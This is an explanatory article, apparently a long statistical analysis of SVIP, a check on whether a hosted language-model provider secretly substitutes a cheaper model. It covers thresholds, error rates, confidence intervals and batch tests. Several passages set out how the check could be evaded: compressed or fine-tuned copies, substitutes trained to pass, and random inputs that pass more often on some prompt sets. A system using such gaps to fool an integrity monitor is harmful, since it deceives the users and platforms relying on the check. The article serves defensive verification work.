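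Reusing the training prompts would break the condition as well. The platform trained the extractor to make distances small on those prompts, so η would be too low for new ones. A less obvious mistake is to pair each calibration prompt with many secrets and count every pair as an independent distance. Sun and colleagues pair each test prompt with 30 secrets, which is reasonable for measuring an average. But a prompt that is difficult for the extractor may give large distances under many secrets, so a thousand prompts with 30 secrets each could provide much less information than 30,000 independent distances. Using one random secret per prompt avoids this problem.

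Even if the condition holds, 5% is an average over prompts. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. A method that is always right for A and always wrong for B is still right 90% of the time. Similarly, an honest provider could fail on 1% of conversational prompts and 41% of programming prompts, and the overall rate would be 5% if programming made up a tenth of the calibration set. A user who sends only programming questions would then wrongly suspect the provider.

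Vovk proved that no useful method can guarantee the rate for every individual prompt without further assumptions. But the platform can calibrate separately for a few broad groups, such as programming, conversation and mathematics, and use a different η for each. The same guarantee then holds within every group. Each group needs its own reasonably large calibration set, so ten groups with 1,000 distances each would require 10,000 prompts. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* similarly adjusts its calibration for the length of the text.

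### Rules that also use a substitute's distances

If the platform has a particular substitute in mind, such as Llama-2-7B, it can fix the false positive rate instead. It runs the substitute on a set of prompts and sets η so that, for example, only 1% of the responses pass. With 1,000 distances from the substitute, η would be the 10th smallest, and the ranking argument gives an expected false positive rate of just under 1%. That η then determines the false negative rate.

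Novello and colleagues describe a standard measure for detecting unfamiliar inputs, which is the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. They warn that such figures can look too good when the test sample is small, because the threshold and the error rate are both estimates.

The greater risk for a platform is setting the threshold against the wrong substitute. At SVIP's threshold for Llama-3.1-70B, Llama-2-7B passes 0.81% of the time and OPT-6.7B passes 2.07% of the time, so a limit set against one does not hold for the other. Choosing the substitute that is hardest to detect can make the check useless. If a quantized copy produced almost the same distances as the original, an η that rejected 99% of the copy's responses would also reject about 99% of the original's.

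Another approach is to minimize the expected cost of errors. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, give the general formula. Let q be the share of responses that come from the specified model, c_N the cost of a false negative, and c_P the cost of a false positive. The expected cost per response is

q(1 − p1)c_N + (1 − q)p0c_P

The platform calculates this for every η and picks the lowest. On a smooth ROC curve, the best point is where the slope equals (1 − q)c_P / (q c_N). Suppose that 90% of responses come from the specified model and the error rates are those in the invented table:

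| Cost of a false positive, relative to a false negative | Best η in the table | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.6 | 2% | 20% |
| 5 times as high | 1.4 | 5% | 8% |
| 20 times as high | 1.2 | 10% | 2% |

This method is right if the inputs are known, but Provost and Fawcett observe that costs and shares are seldom known precisely and often change. For hosted models, q is especially uncertain, and the check itself may change it because providers may cheat less when they expect to be caught.

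Youden's J seems to avoid these difficulties. It is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, J = p1 − p0, and the rule chooses the η that maximizes J. This is the point where the ROC curve is highest above the diagonal. In the invented table, J is 88 points at η = 1.2 and 87 at η = 1.4, so the rule picks 1.2.

J does not take costs or shares as inputs, but it implies a particular combination of them. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that maximizing J minimizes expected cost only when misjudging the rarer kind of case is proportionally more costly. If 90% of responses come from the specified model, J weights one false positive as heavily as nine false negatives. At 99%, the ratio is 99 to one. If the two errors are equally serious and q is 90%, the η that maximizes J produces 92 wrong results per 1,000 responses, compared with 38 at η = 1.6.

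Smits says J can still suit screening for a rare disease, where a positive result only sends the patient to a doctor. A failed response is similar if it only leads the user to send more prompts. *Cut‐points and gray zones*, which discusses blood tests for Alzheimer's disease, notes that results in the overlap between the two groups may count as indeterminate and need further testing. Further testing is much cheaper for a language model than for a patient.

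The cost-based rules are also hard to apply to single responses, because most of the harm comes from the verdict on the provider. One false negative in a batch of 30 may do no harm if the provider still passes overall. The user therefore can't assign a harm to an error on one response before deciding how to combine the responses, and a platform that wants to minimize harm has to choose η and τ together.

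## How often is a single response misjudged in practice?

Sun and colleagues measured SVIP's error rates with eleven models. Five of them, with 13 to 70 billion weights, were the specified models, and six smaller ones, with 1.5 to 7 billion, were the substitutes. The test used 10,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of one million real conversations with language models. SVIP's networks had trained on other prompts from the same collection. Sun and colleagues paired each test prompt with 30 random secrets, so every percentage in this table summarizes 300,000 results:

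| Specified model: | Llama-3.1-70B | Falcon-40B | OPT-30B | GPT-NeoX-20B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest responses that fail | 3.13% | 3.02% | 3.42% | 3.47% | 4.41% |
| GPT2-XL responses that pass | 1.97% | 0.00% | 0.33% | 0.00% | 1.90% |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B responses that pass | 1.04% | 0.01% | 0.61% | 0.00% | 1.77% |
| GPT-J-6B responses that pass | 1.98% | 0.00% | 0.47% | 0.00% | 1.75% |
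| OPT-6.7B responses that pass | 2.07% | 0.00% | 0.83% | 0.00% | 2.03% |
| Vicuna-7B responses that pass | 0.90% | 0.00% | 0.34% | 0.00% | 2.44% |
| Llama-2-7B responses that pass | 0.81% | 0.00% | 0.35% | 0.00% | 2.04% |
| Random numbers that pass | 0.26% | 0.00% | 0.05% | 0.00% | 1.97% |

In the last row, the provider runs no language model at all and gives the extractor random numbers.

The false negative rates are all similar because the percentile rule sets them. The false positive rates never exceed 2.44%, but they vary a lot, mostly with the specified model. Substitutes almost never pass as GPT-NeoX-20B or Falcon-40B, while every substitute passes as Llama-2-13B about 2% of the time. A substitute's size is a poor predictor of how often it passes. GPT2-XL has only 1.5 billion weights, but it passes as Llama-3.1-70B more than twice as often as Llama-2-7B does.

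All eleven models date from 2024 or earlier, and GPT2-XL from 2019. A provider looking for a cheap substitute today would probably choose a newer model. These figures also don't predict how well the extractor for another specified model will work.

### What happens with other kinds of prompts?

The conditions of the main test were favorable because the prompts for training, setting η and testing all came from one collection. Sun and colleagues then tried two other collections without changing the networks or η. ToxicChat contains toxic prompts, including attempts to talk a model out of its rules. The other, web_questions, contains short factual questions, including the earlier example about Grand Bahama.

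| Specified model | False negatives: LMSYS-Chat-1M | ToxicChat | web_questions | Highest false positive rate: LMSYS-Chat-1M | ToxicChat | web_questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 4.41% | 3.40% | 6.80% | 2.44% | 5.12% | 3.27% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 3.47% | 15.35% | 5.72% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| OPT-30B | 3.42% | 2.56% | 6.37% | 0.83% | 0.18% | 0.24% |
| Falcon-40B | 3.02% | 10.30% | 15.98% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
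| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.13% | 9.24% | 13.18% | 2.07% | 6.47% | 4.25% |

Eight of the ten new false negative rates are above the 5% target, and five are above 9%. Falcon-40B's rate on web_questions is more than five times its original rate. Sun and colleagues write that the false negative rate "increases slightly for some models but remains within an acceptable range", but "slightly" is wrong. If the user sends Llama-3.1-70B questions like the one about Grand Bahama, an honest provider will fail the check on about one in eight of them.

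The word "acceptable" is easier to defend, because Sun and colleagues are considering verdicts based on 30 prompts, and an honest provider can fail several of those prompts and still pass overall. But a user who takes 3% as the normal failure rate for an honest provider and then sees 13% could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

The platform can probably fix this for GPT-NeoX-20B and Falcon-40B by choosing a higher η. Honest distances have increased on the new prompts, but the substitutes still almost never pass, so there seems to be room to raise η.

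Llama-3.1-70B is a harder case because both error rates rose at the same η. On ToxicChat, its false negative rate tripled, and the false positive rate for Llama-2-7B rose from 0.81% to 5.36%. Changing η would lower one rate but raise the other. To lower both, the platform would have to improve the extractor.

The results for random numbers may help explain the extra false positives. Random numbers passed as Llama-3.1-70B 0.26% of the time on LMSYS-Chat-1M, 4.40% on ToxicChat and 3.38% on web_questions. They contain no information about the prompt, so the increase must come from the labels. I suspect the labels for the new prompts tend to be closer to what the networks predict from meaningless input, which would let a provider that sends nonsense pass more often without doing anything differently.

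Sun and colleagues also retrained SVIP on two specialized collections: GSM8K, which contains mathematical word problems, and a set of programming problems. They used two specified models and two substitutes:

| Prompts | Specified model | False negative rate | OPT-6.7B passes | Llama-2-7B passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | OPT-30B | 2.28% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B | 1.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
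| Programming | OPT-30B | 1.29% | 1.31% | 0.50% |
| Programming | Llama-3.1-70B | 1.97% | 1.40% | 0.77% |

So SVIP works for mathematics and programming if the platform trains it on such prompts. These runs don't show how accurate it is on prompts unlike its training data, because each run again used one collection for both training and testing. A platform with varied users would need broader training data than LMSYS-Chat-1M, or separate extractors for different kinds of prompts. It would also have to test SVIP on the prompts its users send.

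### How precise are these percentages?

A measured rate is an estimate, and another 10,000 prompts from the same collection would give a slightly different one. The Clopper–Pearson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty for a count of failures. Suppose that x of n independent responses fail. The 95% interval has two limits:

- The lower limit is the failure rate at which x or more failures would occur with a probability of 2.5%.
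- The upper limit is the failure rate at which x or fewer failures would occur with a probability of 2.5%.

Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. If we count each prompt once for now, Llama-3.1-70B's false negative rate of 3.13% corresponds to 313 failures in 10,000, with an interval of 2.80% to 3.49%. The false positive rate of 0.81% for Llama-2-7B corresponds to 81 passes, with an interval of 0.64% to 1.01%.

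The more familiar formula, based on the normal distribution, is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured rate and n is the number of responses. For 313 failures in 10,000, it gives nearly the same interval as Clopper–Pearson, but it is unreliable for small tests. If 3 of 100 honest responses fail, the formula gives −0.3% to 6.3%, which includes impossible negative rates, while the Clopper–Pearson interval is 0.6% to 8.5%.

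Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested both kinds of interval on simulated benchmark results in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. With 100 questions, the normal formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They consider Clopper–Pearson too cautious and prefer the Wilson score interval, which is 1.0% to 8.5% in this example. The difference between Clopper–Pearson and Wilson hardly matters for checking a provider.

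The normal formula fails completely when the measured rate is zero. The interval then has no width, as if the true rate were certainly zero. A better answer comes from asking how high the true rate p could be if n independent trials produced no events. The probability of no events is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3, so p ≈ 3/n for small p

This is the rule of three, which sets the 95% upper limit for an event's rate at about 3/n when the event has not occurred in n trials. Drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that never occurred in a clinical trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. If a check produced no false positives on 10,000 prompts, the upper limit for its false positive rate would be about 0.03%.

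SVIP's zeros may not be exact, however. With 300,000 results, up to 14 passes would still round to 0.00%.

*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* tests a related method and uses the same calculation. None of 112 honest runs failed, and the paper gives an upper limit of 2.64% for the false negative rate. (The rule of three gives 2.68%.) This limit is right if the runs are independent, even though the threshold was the largest of the 112 scores and so none of them could have exceeded it. The true failure rate is above 2.64% only if all 112 scores fell in the lowest 97.36% of the distribution, and the probability of that is 5%.

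### Why 300,000 results are not 300,000 trials

All these intervals assume independent trials, but SVIP's 300,000 results come from only 10,000 prompts, and the 30 results for each prompt may be correlated. A calibration set that reuses prompts has the same problem.

*The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* shows how badly this mistake can distort a result. In its example, a researcher measures two rats ten times each and tests whether they come from a population with an average of 50. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives a p-value of 0.00000027, which looks like overwhelming evidence against an average of 50, but the p-value is 0.287, no real evidence, when the sample is the two rats.

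For SVIP, the size of the effect depends on r, the correlation between two results for the same prompt under different secrets. With n prompts and m secrets each, the results are worth about as much as

nm / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent trials. Sun and colleagues do not report r, but the formula gives the possible range for the 3.13% rate:

| Correlation, r | Equivalent independent trials | 95% margin of error |
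|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | ±0.06 points |
| 0.1 | 76,900 | ±0.12 points |
| 0.5 | 19,400 | ±0.25 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | ±0.34 points |

Counting each prompt once, as in the intervals above, is therefore the cautious choice. If r is small, the true margin is narrower.

The platform doesn't have to guess r. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends averaging repeated answers to each question and then calculating the margin from those averages. For SVIP, this means calculating one failure rate per prompt and basing the interval on how much the 10,000 rates vary. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles paraphrases of the same question similarly, by resampling whole questions. *Repurposing a commercial artificial intelligence vision platform for automated surgical instrument identification* bases its main interval on 22 instruments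 rather than on its 2,200 trials.

Even the 10,000 prompts may not be fully independent. Sun and colleagues split users' prompts into sentences, and two sentences from one conversation are likely to be similar. Miller found that on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was three times as large as the one that treated the questions as independent.

This makes little difference to SVIP's main results, because 10,000 prompts is a large sample even by the cautious count. The widest margin in the table is about a third of a percentage point, while switching to web_questions changed the same rate by ten points. The intervals also apply to only one trained extractor. Each retraining replaces it with one that will have somewhat different error rates, so the platform should measure them again each time.

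### Why there is no single false positive rate

The platform can measure the false positive rate only for the kinds of cheating it thinks of. For all 30 pairs of models they tested, Sun and colleagues lengthened the substitute's vectors with the random projection described earlier, which probably made the substitutes easier to catch. For Llama-2-13B, the six real substitutes passed 1.75% to 2.44% of the time, and random numbers passed 1.97%. The extractor apparently extracted no more information from a real model's scrambled vectors than from noise, so these rates mostly measure how often noise passes.

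Sun and colleagues could easily have tested a substitute with vectors of the right length. They had run both Falcon-40B and Llama-3.1-70B, which both have vectors of 8,192 numbers, so Falcon-40B's vectors would fit the Llama extractor unchanged. A provider could save money by substituting Falcon-40B because it has little more than half as many weights.

The most worrying untested substitutes are altered copies of the specified model. A fine-tuned copy, like the one the intruder installed at Prime Intellect, or a compressed copy also has vectors of the right length, arranged in much the same way as the original's. Cai and colleagues note that compression changes a model's output only slightly. *VeriLLM* found clear differences between the hidden states of a compressed model and those of the original, but it compared them directly. SVIP would catch a compressed copy only if those differences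 pushed the distance above η, and nobody can tell from the published rates whether they would.

A provider can also run the requested model but tamper with how it runs. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on manipulations that include noise in the model's computations and altered prompts, and reports a detection accuracy of 67% for SVIP and 96% for its own method. This is weak evidence about SVIP, since the comparison comes from a rival group and covers behavior that SVIP was not built to detect. The same comparison gives 0% for raw activations, which the paper elsewhere describes as a high-accuracy upper bound. Still, the comparison illustrates that a rate below 3% for swapped models need not hold for other kinds of cheating.

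Error rates can also be higher against a provider that prepares for the test. Even among the substitutes that Sun and colleagues tested, the false positive rate for Llama-3.1-70B reached 6.47% on one set of prompts, eight times the 0.81% for Llama-2-7B. A cautious platform would therefore not plan around the lower figure alone.

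## How do many responses combine into one verdict?

The user sends B prompts, counts the passes, K, and rejects the provider if the share K/B is below the batch threshold τ.

The example again uses Llama-3.1-70B as the requested model and Llama-2-7B as the substitute (p1 = 96.87%, p0 = 0.81%), with 30 prompts. The calculations assume, as Sun and colleagues do, that the provider runs the same model on every prompt and that errors on different prompts are independent.

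### The exact error rates

Suppose the provider is honest and exactly 4 of its 30 responses fail. For any particular four responses, the probability is 0.0313⁴ × 0.9687²⁶. There are 27,405 ways to choose four responses out of 30, so the total probability is 1.15%. This is the binomial formula. For a pass rate p, it gives

P(K = k) = C(B, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴮ⁻ᵏ

where C(B, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses out of B. Adding up the outcomes that lead to a wrong verdict gives both batch errors:

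- Type-I error = the sum of C(B, k) p1ᵏ (1 − p1)ᴮ⁻ᵏ over every k below τB
- Type-II error = the sum of C(B, k) p0ᵏ (1 − p0)ᴮ⁻ᵏ over every k from τB up to B

At τ = 0.5, a provider needs at least 15 passes. The type-I error is then 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ and the type-II error is 6 × 10⁻²⁴. (Sun and colleagues print a much smaller type-I error because they use a normal approximation.)

Factories have long used the same test on deliveries of parts. *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes a buyer who inspects n parts and accepts the delivery if at most c are defective. The type-I error, called the producer's risk, is customarily limited to 5%, and the type-II error, called the consumer's risk, to 10%.

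### Why counting is enough

If p1 and p0 are known and the results are independent, the user gains nothing from methods more elaborate than counting, such as looking for runs of failures or giving later responses more weight.

To see why, compare how probable the observed results are under each hypothesis. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the results if the provider is honest, divided by their probability if it is dishonest:

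L = (p1/p0)ᴷ × ((1 − p1)/(1 − p0))ᴮ⁻ᴷ

In the example, every pass multiplies L by about 120 and every failure divides it by about 32. L therefore depends only on K, the number of passes, and rises with it, so rejecting providers with a low L is the same as rejecting those with few passes.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test can beat one based on L. If H(x) is the probability of a set of results x from an honest provider and D(x) is its probability from a dishonest one, the test rejects whenever H(x)/D(x) is below some constant c. Stanford's *Simple alternatives and the Neyman-Pearson lemma* (2016) gives a short proof of the lemma.

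- The quantity cD(x) − H(x) is positive for every x that the test rejects, and zero or negative for every other x. No other choice of results to reject can give a larger total.
- Over the rejected results, D(x) adds up to the chance of catching a dishonest provider (the power), and H(x) adds up to the type-I error. So c × power − type-I error is at least as large for this test as for any other.
- A rival test with the same or a lower type-I error therefore can't have more power.

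The user also doesn't need to know p0, the substitute's pass rate, to use the best test. *Theory of Statistical Inference* (Evans, 2026) shows that once the type-I error is fixed, the cutoff depends only on B and the pass rate under the null hypothesis. The same test is therefore the most powerful against every substitute that passes less often than the specified model, although its type-II error still depends on the substitute.

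### What SVIP's theorem guarantees

Sun and colleagues prove that both errors shrink exponentially as B grows, for any τ between p0 and p1:

- Type-I error ≤ exp(−2B(p1 − τ)²)
- Type-II error ≤ exp(−2B(τ − p0)²)

Both bounds follow from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent results can stray from its expected value. For the type-II error, the argument has three steps:

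1. A dishonest provider gets Bp0 passes on average and needs at least Bτ. For any s > 0, K reaches Bτ exactly when exp(s(K − Bp0)) reaches exp(sB(τ − p0)). A quantity that is never negative reaches a level a with a probability of at most its mean divided by a. So the type-II error is at most the mean of exp(s(K − Bp0)), divided by exp(sB(τ − p0)).
2. Because the results are independent, this mean is a product of B equal factors, one per response. Hoeffding showed that each factor is at most exp(s²/8) when every result lies between 0 and 1.
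3. The bound is therefore exp(Bs²/8 − sB(τ − p0)). It is smallest at s = 4(τ − p0), which gives exp(−2B(τ − p0)²).

The same argument applied to failures instead of passes gives the type-I bound.

These bounds hold for every B, but at τ = 0.5 and B = 30 they give 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ and 5.0 × 10⁻⁷, which are billions of times larger than the exact errors. The bounds are this loose because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the fact that each result lies between 0 and 1, and doesn't account for how little the results vary when 97% of them are the same.

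Sun and colleagues also write that if both single-response error rates are below 5%, 30 prompts push both batch errors below 10⁻⁵, but they don't say which τ this requires. At τ = 0.5, the bound is exp(−2 × 30 × 0.45²) = 5.3 × 10⁻⁶, so the claim holds. The bound proves the claim only for τ between about 0.488 and 0.512, but the exact sums show that it holds for any τ above 0.30 and up to 0.70. Outside that range, a batch error can be much higher. At τ = 0.85, an honest provider with a 5% failure rate would be wrongly rejected 1.6% of the time.

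### Three ways to choose τ

The simplest choice is τ = 0.5, roughly halfway between p0 and p1.

A second choice is the point where the likelihoods balance, so that the user picks whichever hypothesis makes the results more probable. Setting L = 1 and solving for K/B gives

τ = ln((1 − p0)/(1 − p1)) / [ln((1 − p0)/(1 − p1)) + ln(p1/p0)]

In the example this is 3.456/8.240, or about 0.42. It is below 0.5 because a pass is stronger evidence of honesty than a failure is of dishonesty. With 13 passes out of 30, the results are 31 times as probable from an honest provider as from a dishonest one, but with 12 passes they are 121 times as probable from a dishonest provider.

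The third choice is the strictest τ that keeps the type-I error under 1%. With 30 prompts, the user rejects the provider at five or more failures.

| Batch size | Rule | Passes needed | Type-I error | Type-II error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | τ = 0.5 | 15 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 6 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| 30 | Balanced likelihoods (τ ≈ 0.42) | 13 | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 30 | Type-I error under 1% | 26 | 0.22% | 1 × 10⁻⁵⁰ |
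| 10 | τ = 0.5 | 5 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10 | Balanced likelihoods (τ ≈ 0.42) | 5 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10 | Type-I error under 1% | 8 | 0.31% | 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

A user who considers one error more serious than the other can adjust the required number of passes, but it hardly changes. If a type-II error is considered a million times as bad as a type-I error, the requirement rises only from 13 to 15 passes out of 30, because each extra pass changes the likelihood ratio by a factor of almost 4,000.

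The 1% rule rejects a provider with 25 passes, even though that result is about 10⁴⁴ times as probable from Llama-3.1-70B as from Llama-2-7B. Evans points out that tests with a fixed type-I error can reject the hypothesis that the data favor. The 1% rule makes sense only if the user is also worried about substitutes that pass much more often than Llama-2-7B.

### Why τ moves in steps

The number of passes is a whole number, so many values of τ give the same rule. With 30 prompts, every τ above 25/30 and up to 26/30 requires 26 passes. With 10 prompts, τ = 0.42 and τ = 0.5 both require five passes, so two rows of the table are identical.

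The type-I error also changes in steps. It is 6.6% if the user rejects at three or more failures out of 30, 1.4% at four or more, and 0.22% at five or more. No whole-number limit gives exactly 1%. Stanford describes the theoretical remedy of deciding borderline cases at random. To reach 1%, the user would always reject at five or more failures and would reject 68% of the providers with exactly four. A provider could reasonably object to losing customers through a random draw, so a fixed limit of five, which keeps the error below 1%, is the better choice.

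The steps also make it risky to reuse the same τ for a different batch size. At τ = 0.85, an honest provider fails the test 0.22% of the time with 30 prompts but 3.7% of the time with 10. A platform should state the rule as a number of passes out of a given number of prompts.

### How many prompts the user needs

Detecting a provider that always runs Llama-2-7B takes very few prompts. With three prompts and a rule that requires two passes, the type-I error is 0.29% and the type-II error is 0.02%. With nine prompts and four required passes, both errors are below one in a million.

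The user can reduce the average number of prompts further by deciding in stages. In an example from *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a buyer inspects either 134 parts at once, or 88 parts and then another 88 only if the first result is unclear. Both plans wrongly accept a bad delivery about 8% of the time, but the second needs fewer inspections on average. Similarly, a user of SVIP could send three prompts and stop if all the results agree. An honest provider passes all three 91% of the time. The user has to fix the rules for both stages in advance.

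### Choosing τ when the rates are uncertain

The reason to send 30 prompts is that the real error rates may differ from the measured ones. Once the calculated error is 10⁻²⁰, it matters far less than the chance that an assumption is wrong. Two cases are especially important for τ.

The first is an honest provider whose responses fail more often than expected, as 13.18% of Llama-3.1-70B's did on web_questions. The second is a substitute that passes far more often than Llama-2-7B, such as a compressed copy of the specified model or an imitation trained to pass. The table uses an assumed pass rate of 50% for such a substitute, roughly the level Sun and colleagues tolerate before changing the secret.

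| Passes needed out of 30 | Honest provider rejected (13.18% of responses fail) | Substitute accepted (50% of responses pass) |
|---|---|---|
| 13 (τ ≈ 0.42) | 0.0000003% | 82% |
| 15 (τ = 0.5) | 0.00002% | 57% |
| 21 (τ = 0.7) | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| 26 (τ = 0.85) | 36% | 0.003% |

Sun and colleagues say that batch errors stay near zero on web_questions with 30 prompts, which is true for τ = 0.5 and the substitutes they tested. But the 1% rule, which looked safe for honest providers, would reject more than a third of them. The two lower thresholds rarely reject honest providers but usually accept the harder substitute.

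A τ of about 0.7 handles both cases reasonably well and still keeps both errors below 10⁻⁷ in the original example. Factory inspectors choose their limits similarly. They pick a defect rate to accept and a higher one to reject, then look for the n and c that separate the two. A platform could do this with the highest failure rate it has measured for honest responses and the highest pass rate at which it is determined to catch a dishonest provider.

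### Choosing η and τ together

The best τ depends on p1 and p0, which depend on the distance threshold η. A platform that knows the batch size can find the best τ for each η and compare the resulting batch errors.

Here is that calculation for the invented ROC figures from earlier, with 10 prompts and τ at the point where the likelihoods balance:

| η | p1 | p0 | Passes needed out of 10 | Honest providers rejected, per 100,000 | Dishonest providers accepted, per 100,000 |
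|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 70% | 0.5% | 2 | 14 | 110 |
| 1.2 | 90% | 2% | 4 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| 1.4 | 95% | 8% | 6 | 6.4 | 4.1 |
| 1.6 | 98% | 20% | 7 | 3.1 | 86 |
| 1.8 | 99.5% | 40% | 9 | 110 | 168 |

The best η for the batch is 1.2. The percentile rule would give 1.4, which produces more than twice as many wrong verdicts if honest and dishonest providers are equally common. The cost rule for single responses gave 1.6 when 90% of responses were genuine and both errors were equally serious, but 1.6 is much worse than 1.2 for the batch. A false negative rate of 10% does little harm when an honest provider can fail six of 10 prompts and still pass overall.

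For larger batches, there is a shortcut that doesn't require trying every τ. The Chernoff information measures how fast both errors can shrink together:

C = −ln of the minimum, over s between 0 and 1, of [p1ˢ p0¹⁻ˢ + (1 − p1)ˢ (1 − p0)¹⁻ˢ]

With the best τ, the errors shrink roughly like exp(−BC), so the platform should pick the η with the largest C. In the invented example, C is 0.82 at η = 1.2 and 0.71 at the percentile rule's η = 1.4, so the percentile rule needs about 15% more prompts for the same reliability. For SVIP's measured rates, C is 1.34, so each extra prompt divides both errors by almost four.

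*Model-Driven Deep Learning for Distributed Detection with Binary Quantization (2024)* uses the same criterion for sensors that each report one bit, and finds that identical cuts are optimal when the sensors' measurements follow the same distribution. By this criterion, the platform therefore gains nothing from varying η across the responses in a batch. *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints (2025)* relates the number of samples to a similar quantity, the Hellinger divergence between the two distributions after the cut. By that quantity, 1.2 is also the better choice here.

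Youden's J, p1 − p0, also happens to be largest at 1.2, but it can be a poor guide for batches because it depends only on the difference between the two rates. A difference of two points is much easier to detect near zero than near 50%. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2022), in *Communication-constrained hypothesis testing*, construct a case where one outcome occurs with a small probability under the first hypothesis and never under the second. If that probability is 1%, a cut that isolates the rare outcome has a 95% chance of revealing it at least once in 299 samples. The cut that maximizes J produces rates of 52% and 50%, which take about 6,800 samples to tell apart with 5% errors.

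All of these methods need a value for p0. If a platform has no convincing substitute to test, it can keep the percentile rule for η and rely on a fairly high τ.

### What a pass or fail leaves out

A distance just below η and a distance near zero each count as one pass, although the second is better evidence for the specified model. The user has already calculated the distances, so averaging them would take almost no extra computation.

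The loss depends on how far apart the two distributions are. *Energy Efficient Decentralized Detection Based on Bit-optimal Multi-hop Transmission (2012)* considers two normal distributions whose means are two standard deviations apart. The Chernoff information is 0.5 if the sensors send their full measurements, but 0.31 if they send one bit per measurement, with the cut halfway between the means. The user would then need about 1.6 times as many samples. *Checking assumptions*, which discusses sex and gender in health research, notes that splitting a measurement at its median can be equivalent to discarding 36% of the data. The loss grows as the cut moves away from the middle.

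This is a drawback of putting η at the 95th percentile. Suppose a compressed copy increases the average distance by only half a standard deviation, and that distances are normally distributed. To keep both batch errors at 1%, the user would need:

- 87 prompts when averaging the distances
- about 135 prompts when counting passes, with η halfway between the two averages
- roughly 300 prompts when counting passes, with η at the 95th percentile

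For Llama-2-7B, the loss does not matter in practice because a few prompts are enough either way. Pensia and colleagues also prove that reducing each sample to one bit with a well-chosen cut raises the required number of samples by at most a logarithmic factor.

In *DiFR*, Karvonen and colleagues average continuous scores, and they call a simple match-or-mismatch score "inherently worse" because it discards information. Averaging can help a lot even when each token gives only weak evidence. A 4-bit copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B scored worse than the original 53% of the time on single tokens, barely above chance, but 98% of the time when scores were averaged over 100 tokens and 99.9% over 300.

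In an average, unlike in a count, one extreme value can outweigh many ordinary ones. Karvonen and colleagues therefore cap the highest scores, and a well-chosen cap reduced the number of tokens they needed by more than a factor of five. Averages can also miss rare faults. When they made the sampler choose at random between the top two tokens 1% of the time, the average score did not reveal the fault in Qwen3-30B-A3B. A score based only on the most extreme 0.01% of values separated faulty from honest batches perfectly at 10,000 tokens.

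## How far can the normal approximation be trusted?

Sun and colleagues calculate their batch errors with the normal distribution, or bell curve, instead of adding up binomial probabilities. This approximation works well for moderate error rates and large batches. In their main example, though, its estimate of the chance of wrongly rejecting an honest provider is about 5 × 10³² times too small.

### Where the formulas come from

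If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, a response that passes with probability p has an average result of p. Squaring a 1 or a 0 doesn't change it, so the average squared result is also p, and the variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). The variances of independent results add, so the share of passes among B independent responses has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/B.

By the central limit theorem, the distribution of this share gets closer to a normal distribution as B grows. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. Then:

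- Type-I error ≈ Φ((τ − p1)/√(p1(1 − p1)/B))
- Type-II error ≈ 1 − Φ((τ − p0)/√(p0(1 − p0)/B))

The fraction inside Φ is the distance from the expected share to τ, measured in standard deviations. For Llama-3.1-70B and 30 prompts, one standard deviation is 3.18 percentage points. A τ of 0.5 is therefore 14.74 standard deviations below the expected share of 96.87%.

### SVIP's published error rates

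For this τ, with Llama-2-7B as the substitute, Sun and colleagues report a type-I error of 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁹ and a type-II error of 0.0.

The formula gives the first number, but the exact value is 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁷. This is easy to check, because 97% of it is the probability of exactly 16 failures, which is 145,422,675 × 0.0313¹⁶ × 0.9687¹⁴, or 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁷.

The second number can't really be zero, because 15 false positives in 30 responses are very unlikely but possible. The exact type-II error is 5.9 × 10⁻²⁴, and the normal formula gives about 10⁻¹⁹⁸. The zero is probably a rounding error. Computers usually store about 16 significant digits, so they round Φ(30.06) to 1 and compute 1 − Φ(30.06) as 0.

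Here are the type-I errors for several thresholds, still with 30 prompts:

| τ | Failures that lead to rejection | Exact | Normal | Chernoff bound | Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 or more | 1.4% | 1.5% | 22% | 75% |
| 0.85 | 5 or more | 0.22% | 0.009% | 2.4% | 43% |
| 0.8 | 7 or more | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 18% |
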